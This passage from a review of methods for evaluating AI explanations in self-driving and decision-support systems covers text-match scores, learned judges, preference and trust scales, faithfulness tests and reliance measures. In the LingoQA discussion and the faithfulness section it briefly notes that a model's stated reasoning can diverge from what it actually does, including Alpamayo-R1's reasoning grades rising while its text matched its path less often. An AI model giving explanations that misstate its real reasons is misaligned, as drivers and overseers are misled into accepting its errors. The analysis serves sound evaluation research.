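The oldest text scores count matching words. BLEU is based on the share of short word sequences in the machine's text that also occur in a human reference. METEOR also measures how much of the reference the machine's text covers, and CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that are common across the dataset.

Suppose the reference explanation is "Slowing because a pedestrian is crossing the road." The explanation "Slowing because a cyclist is crossing the road" is wrong, but it matches seven of the reference's eight words and five of its seven pairs of adjacent words. "Braking for someone who is walking across" is right, but it matches only one word and no pairs.

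To get round this problem, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LingoQA*, trained a program to judge meaning instead. They work at Wayve, a self-driving company in London, and wanted to score models that answer questions about driving videos, including why the car is doing something. Their test has 500 questions with two human answers each. The judge is a small text classifier, *F*, which takes the question, a human answer and the model's answer, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. The score is the better of two comparisons:

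*S* = max[*F*(answer, reference 1), *F*(answer, reference 2)]

The researchers had people rate the answers of 17 models, then compared the models' average ratings with their automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.95 for the judge, 0.88 for METEOR, 0.85 for CIDEr and 0.84 for BLEU. But some of the individual results show what each score misses:

| Who answered | Rating by people | Judge | BLEU |
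|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw five frames of video | 93.3% | 96.6% | 81.0 |
| People who saw one frame | – | 81.8% | 10.6 |
| GPT-4V, an OpenAI model | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6.3 |
| Fuyu, another general-purpose model | 17.7% | 45.4% | 1.9 |
| A language model that saw no images | – | 38.8% | 10.1 |

A model that was never given images of the road scored about as well on BLEU as people who had seen one frame, and better than GPT-4V. The judge ranks these three more sensibly, but it still accepted 38.8% of the answers from the model without images. That model had been trained on similar questions, so it could often predict what people say about driving.

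Fuyu's answers were long and usually wrong, yet the judge rated them more than twice as highly as people did. The judge does not receive the video, and it was trained on answers in the short style of the human references. Marcu and colleagues warn that the judge may not work on new questions.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would show only that an answer agrees with what a person wrote about the scene, not that it gives the car's real reason or that the car responded correctly. NVIDIA saw this problem with Alpamayo-R1, whose reasoning grades rose while its text matched its path less often.

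Text scores also don't reflect information that would help people check an explanation. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that describes the main hazard in a driving scene and gives the coordinates of a box around it. When the researchers removed the box, the score for locating hazards fell from 61.2 to zero because there was no box to score, but the CIDEr score for the description fell only from 277.5 to 276.1. Without the box, a person would lose the quickest way to check whether the model meant the right object.

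### Side-by-side preference

Gao and colleagues also asked people directly. They showed 25 licensed drivers, aged 20 to 32, 30 difficult scenes with two explanations each, one from UniDrive and one from an older video model, Video-LLaMA. The drivers chose the better explanation on three criteria:

| Criterion | UniDrive | Video-LLaMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More valuable information for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
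| More precise description of the scene | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| More trusted in the driver's own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

A preference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, and comparing two explanations is easier than scoring one from 1 to 10. But a comparison can't show whether either explanation is good enough to use. The drivers also judged which explanation would help with a safe decision, but they didn't make any decisions themselves, so nobody found out whether they were right.

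UniDrive did better on trust than on precision, so in at least 5.2% of the comparisons, drivers trusted it more without finding its description more precise. Gao and colleagues argue that the result reflects more than a preference for fluent text, because UniDrive's explanations identify the hazard and give a reason that people can check. That may be true, but the study didn't separate these qualities from fluency.

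In one of UniDrive's mistakes, a pedestrian was walking in the car's lane, but the model described a parked vehicle and advised the driver to "move slightly and pass". If drivers preferred this explanation to a clumsier one that mentioned the pedestrian, their preference would be a dangerous guide to quality. The researchers report only overall percentages, so we don't know what drivers did when UniDrive chose the wrong hazard. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, people narrowly preferred reasoning that began with a plan over plain steps, although they caught far fewer errors when using it.

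### Satisfaction and trust scales

Rating scales ask about one explanation or system at a time. The best-known ones for this purpose come from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, who define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Their satisfaction scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The explanation:

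- helps me understand how the system works
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells me how to use the system
- is useful to my goals
- shows me how accurate the system is
- lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to

The last two concern assessment, but they still record an opinion. Someone who wrongly believes they can spot the system's mistakes will agree strongly with both.

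Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale in two ways. They asked 35 people at a research meeting whether each statement was essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, and dropped a ninth statement about irrelevant details that many found confusing. They then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that was not quite significant with so few people. (Eight statements can total only 40 points, so the volunteers probably used the nine-statement draft.)

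The bad explanations were thin and contained irrelevant details and false statements, so the test shows that the scale can detect an obviously poor explanation. A polished explanation with a false reason would be much harder to detect. Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

The trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend has eight statements, which cover whether the user is confident in the system, finds it predictable and reliable, feels safe relying on it, thinks it works quickly, is wary of it, thinks it does better than a novice, and likes using it. The reliability statement includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If a system is right 80% of the time, a well-informed user should disagree strongly, which lowers the total. A higher score can therefore mean that an explanation has given people a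 less accurate idea of the system.

Hoffman and colleagues say that trust can be justified or unjustified, and that a person may reasonably trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others. They recommend asking people about their trust repeatedly during an experiment to see how it changes. This is good advice, especially if researchers ask just after the system makes a mistake, but the answers are useful only alongside a record of when the system was right.

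According to the systematic review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, some studies measure trust with a single question and others with the percentage of recommendations that people agree with. Agreement measures behaviour rather than opinion, but it counts accepting a wrong recommendation as a success.

### Tests of faithfulness

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change the stated reasons, or the things those reasons refer to, and measure how much the response changes, as in the experiments that edited Alpamayo's text. These tests are especially important for language models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear whether these models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they show users.

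A good result on these tests rules out one way an explanation could mislead people. It can't show that anyone's assessments improved, because no users take part.

A perfectly faithful explanation can still be useless. A printout of every calculation in the planner would be faithful, but no driver could read it. A faithful message can also persuade a driver to accept a mistake. For example, if the car's software registers an obstacle that isn't there, a driver in fog might believe the message "Obstacle ahead".

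### Predicting what the system will do

An explanation that improves a person's mental model should help them predict the system's responses. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two tests of this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

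*GANterfactual* tested whether people without medical training could predict what a model would decide about a chest X-ray, then asked them to describe what they thought the model paid attention to when it predicted pneumonia or healthy lungs. Motional's online studies also asked people to predict what the car would do.

A high score on a test of how well people predict a system's responses doesn't always mean that they understand the system. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person can solve all 100 unaided. If that person predicts that the system will always be right, they score 80% without knowing anything about it, but miss all 20 of its errors. Researchers should therefore report separately how well people predict the system's errors. They also have to keep the system's response out of the explanation, since anyone who reads "Braking for a pedestrian" can predict that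 the car will brake.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. They also recommend using more than one test, because people in earlier research could run a simulated factory process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

A person who can predict a system's response may still be unable to judge whether the response is good. For example, a driver may know from experience that the car will pass a cyclist with half a metre to spare, and wrongly think that this is enough.

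### Testing people's understanding of crashes

A quiz can also test understanding, but its value depends on where the questions come from. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 83 people six 30-second videos of crashes and near-crashes, supposedly from a self-driving car. One group saw only the videos. The others also got a written explanation, a chance to question a language model that spoke as the car, or both. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz about each event.

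| What people got | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 56.7 |
| Answers to their questions | 58.3 |
| Written explanation | 65.1 |
| Written explanation and answers | 65.1 |

The written explanation helped significantly, but answers to people's questions did not, either alone or combined with the explanation. One reason is that people often asked about other things. Without a written explanation, only 42% of their questions concerned the event they had just watched.

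The quiz had right answers, unlike a satisfaction rating. However, the researchers based both the quiz and the written explanations on the same expert notes on each video, so the explanations contained the answers. The gain of about eight points may show only that people remembered what they had read.

The notes also described human drivers, because the videos came from a study of ordinary driving. The researchers rewrote the notes as if the car were speaking. In one, the "car" said it had got too close to the vehicle in front because its attention had been on communication. That is a reasonable account of a distracted person, but it doesn't help people understand how an automated car decides.

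People may even have learned something false. In a second quiz, about self-driving cars in general, every participant answered that the cars can't recognise a vehicle stopped ahead, although they can. Molaei and colleagues think that watching crashes caused by human drivers' mistakes made people critical of self-driving cars' abilities.

### Accepting right responses and rejecting wrong ones

To measure reliance directly, researchers give people a mixture of right and wrong responses and count what they accept. Suppose a system gives 100 responses, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without an explanation, people accept 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation makes them accept more of both, while a checkable one makes them accept only more of the right ones. The table uses made-up numbers and adds people who accept everything:

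| | Right responses accepted (of 80) | Wrong responses accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Accuracy | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70% | 10 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80% | 4 |
| Checkable explanation | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 10 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 |

Accuracy here is the share of assessments that are correct, so accuracy with the checkable explanation is (70 + 10)/100 = 80%. Both explanations raise accuracy by ten points, and so does accepting every response. A study that measured trust by agreement would rank the persuasive explanation well above the checkable one, although people who saw the persuasive explanation missed six more errors than people who saw no explanation.

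One way to separate better judgement from greater willingness to accept is the measure of sensitivity that goes with Benk and Miller's measure of caution:

*d*′ = *Z*(share of right responses accepted) − *Z*(share of wrong responses accepted)

Here *Z* again converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is 0.67 without an explanation, 0.80 with the persuasive one and 1.15 with the checkable one. The persuasive explanation mostly made people more willing to accept the system's responses.

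### Why rare errors make accuracy misleading

The choice of explanation depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes, as well as on sensitivity. Suppose the car may have missed a pedestrian, and accepting a wrong response does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If rejecting a right response counts as 1 unit of harm, the persuasive explanation leads to 4 + 16 × 20 = 324 units, compared with 210 for the checkable explanation and 220 for no explanation. In this case the persuasive explanation is worse than none, despite its higher accuracy.

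In phantom braking, overriding necessary braking is the more harmful mistake. If we reverse the ratio, the persuasive explanation leads to a harm of 4 × 20 + 16 = 96, compared with 210 for the checkable one and 410 for none. Accepting every response leads to the least harm, 20. The persuasive explanation can therefore be safer than the checkable one when a car brakes, but more dangerous when it doesn't. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so researchers need to report the acceptance of right and wrong responses separately.

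Accuracy becomes even less informative when errors are rare. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 responses are wrong. A person who accepts every response is 99% accurate but catches no errors. A person who catches all ten errors but also rejects 20 correct responses scores lower, at 98%.

Rare errors are also hard to study. If 100 people each assess 30 responses from this system, only about 30 of their assessments will be of wrong responses. If they catch half of those errors, the 95% interval for their true rate would run from roughly 32% to 68%, which is too wide to compare most explanations. Researchers therefore include far more errors than a good system would make. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with language models, for instance, half the answers were wrong. This makes the estimate more precise, but people who see many errors probably become more watchful, so they may catch a larger share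 than they would in a car that makes one mistake a month.

Even this measure can overstate how much an explanation helps. People may catch an error because the task is easy, or catch more errors because a long explanation made them suspicious of everything. Researchers can check for the first by comparing them with people who saw no explanation, and for the second by counting how often they reject right responses. Researchers also need to give people no more time than they would have in real use. Fok and Weld pointed out a weakness in counting outcomes, which is that a sensible decision can turn out badly, but this matters less over many responses than over one.

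### Eight kinds of explanation in one experiment

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared people's ratings of explanations with the decisions they made. They gave 286 people common-sense questions about imaginary characters, along with suggestions from a virtual assistant. In the main part of the experiment, 5 of the assistant's 14 suggestions were wrong. Each person saw one kind of explanation, or none, and the explanations of wrong suggestions supported the wrong answer. Afterwards, people rated the explanations on 30 statements about how clear, usable and repeatable the assistant's reasoning was, and filled in a separate trust questionnaire.

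| Explanation | Rating (30 to 210) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win | 177 | 64.7 |
| Three similar cases and their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant detail | 170 | 63.5 |
| A relevance score for each detail | 167 | 61.8 |
| The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A flow chart of true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
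| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated the probabilities significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. They rated the first kind in the table significantly higher than no explanation. Percentages of experts and probabilities convey much the same information, but their ratings differed by 21 points. The questionnaire ratings apparently depend on how an explanation presents its information as well as on the information itself.

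The kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust, how many questions people answered correctly, how often they followed right or wrong suggestions, or how long they took. If the researchers had used only their questionnaire, they would have concluded that one kind was clearly better.

The explanations may still have differed in usefulness. Each group had about 36 people, who together assessed some 180 wrong suggestions, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between two groups. The researchers also told participants that each suggestion came from a different assistant, so participants had little reason to learn how any one assistant behaved.

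Across all participants, the ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy, so they seem to account for about 31% of the variation in trust and 2% of the variation in accuracy (the squares of the correlations). Even the 2% may not mean that good explanations led to better answers. People saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so those who had done well may have rated the explanations higher.

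### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

What a study shows also depends on who takes part and what they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** the people who would use the system do the real task or part of it.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special expertise, do a simpler task that keeps the essential features of the real one.
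- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a score that stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The level and the measure are separate choices, as some of the studies show:

| Measure | Real task or part of it | Simplified task with people | No people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | – | – | LingoQA's judge |
| Preference | – | UniDrive's 30 scenes | – |
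| Satisfaction and trust | Sleep specialists' ratings | Kaufman's driving videos | – |
| Faithfulness | – | – | Edits to Alpamayo's text |
| Prediction | – | Motional's online studies | – |
| Reliance | Jabbour's clinicians | Mazes with wrong exits | – |

A realistic setting can't make up for a weak measure. The sleep specialists' trust ratings were a poor measure of their judgement, even though they worked on real recordings. The maze tasks were artificial, but researchers could use them to measure whether people caught wrong suggestions.

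Tests without people are cheap and repeatable, so they suit developers comparing dozens of versions of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the score reflects something useful. Marcu and colleagues partly checked this by comparing their judge with human ratings. But those ratings concerned whether answers were correct, so a good score has not been shown to predict better assessments by drivers.

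Simplified tasks let researchers control what participants see and recruit many more of them. But in many of these experiments, researchers wrote the explanations, as they did for all of those in Silva and colleagues' comparison. The results show how much carefully written explanations can help, and explanations that a system generates may help less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much human-written explanations help people with the real task, and using that as a standard for machine explanations to meet.

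Driving simulator studies fall near the boundary between the first two levels. Ordinary drivers are the real users of partial automation, and supervising a simulated car is part of the real task, but nobody gets hurt if they fail. Wang and colleagues' study of silent failures belongs here because it had ordinary drivers supervise a simulated car that made mistakes.
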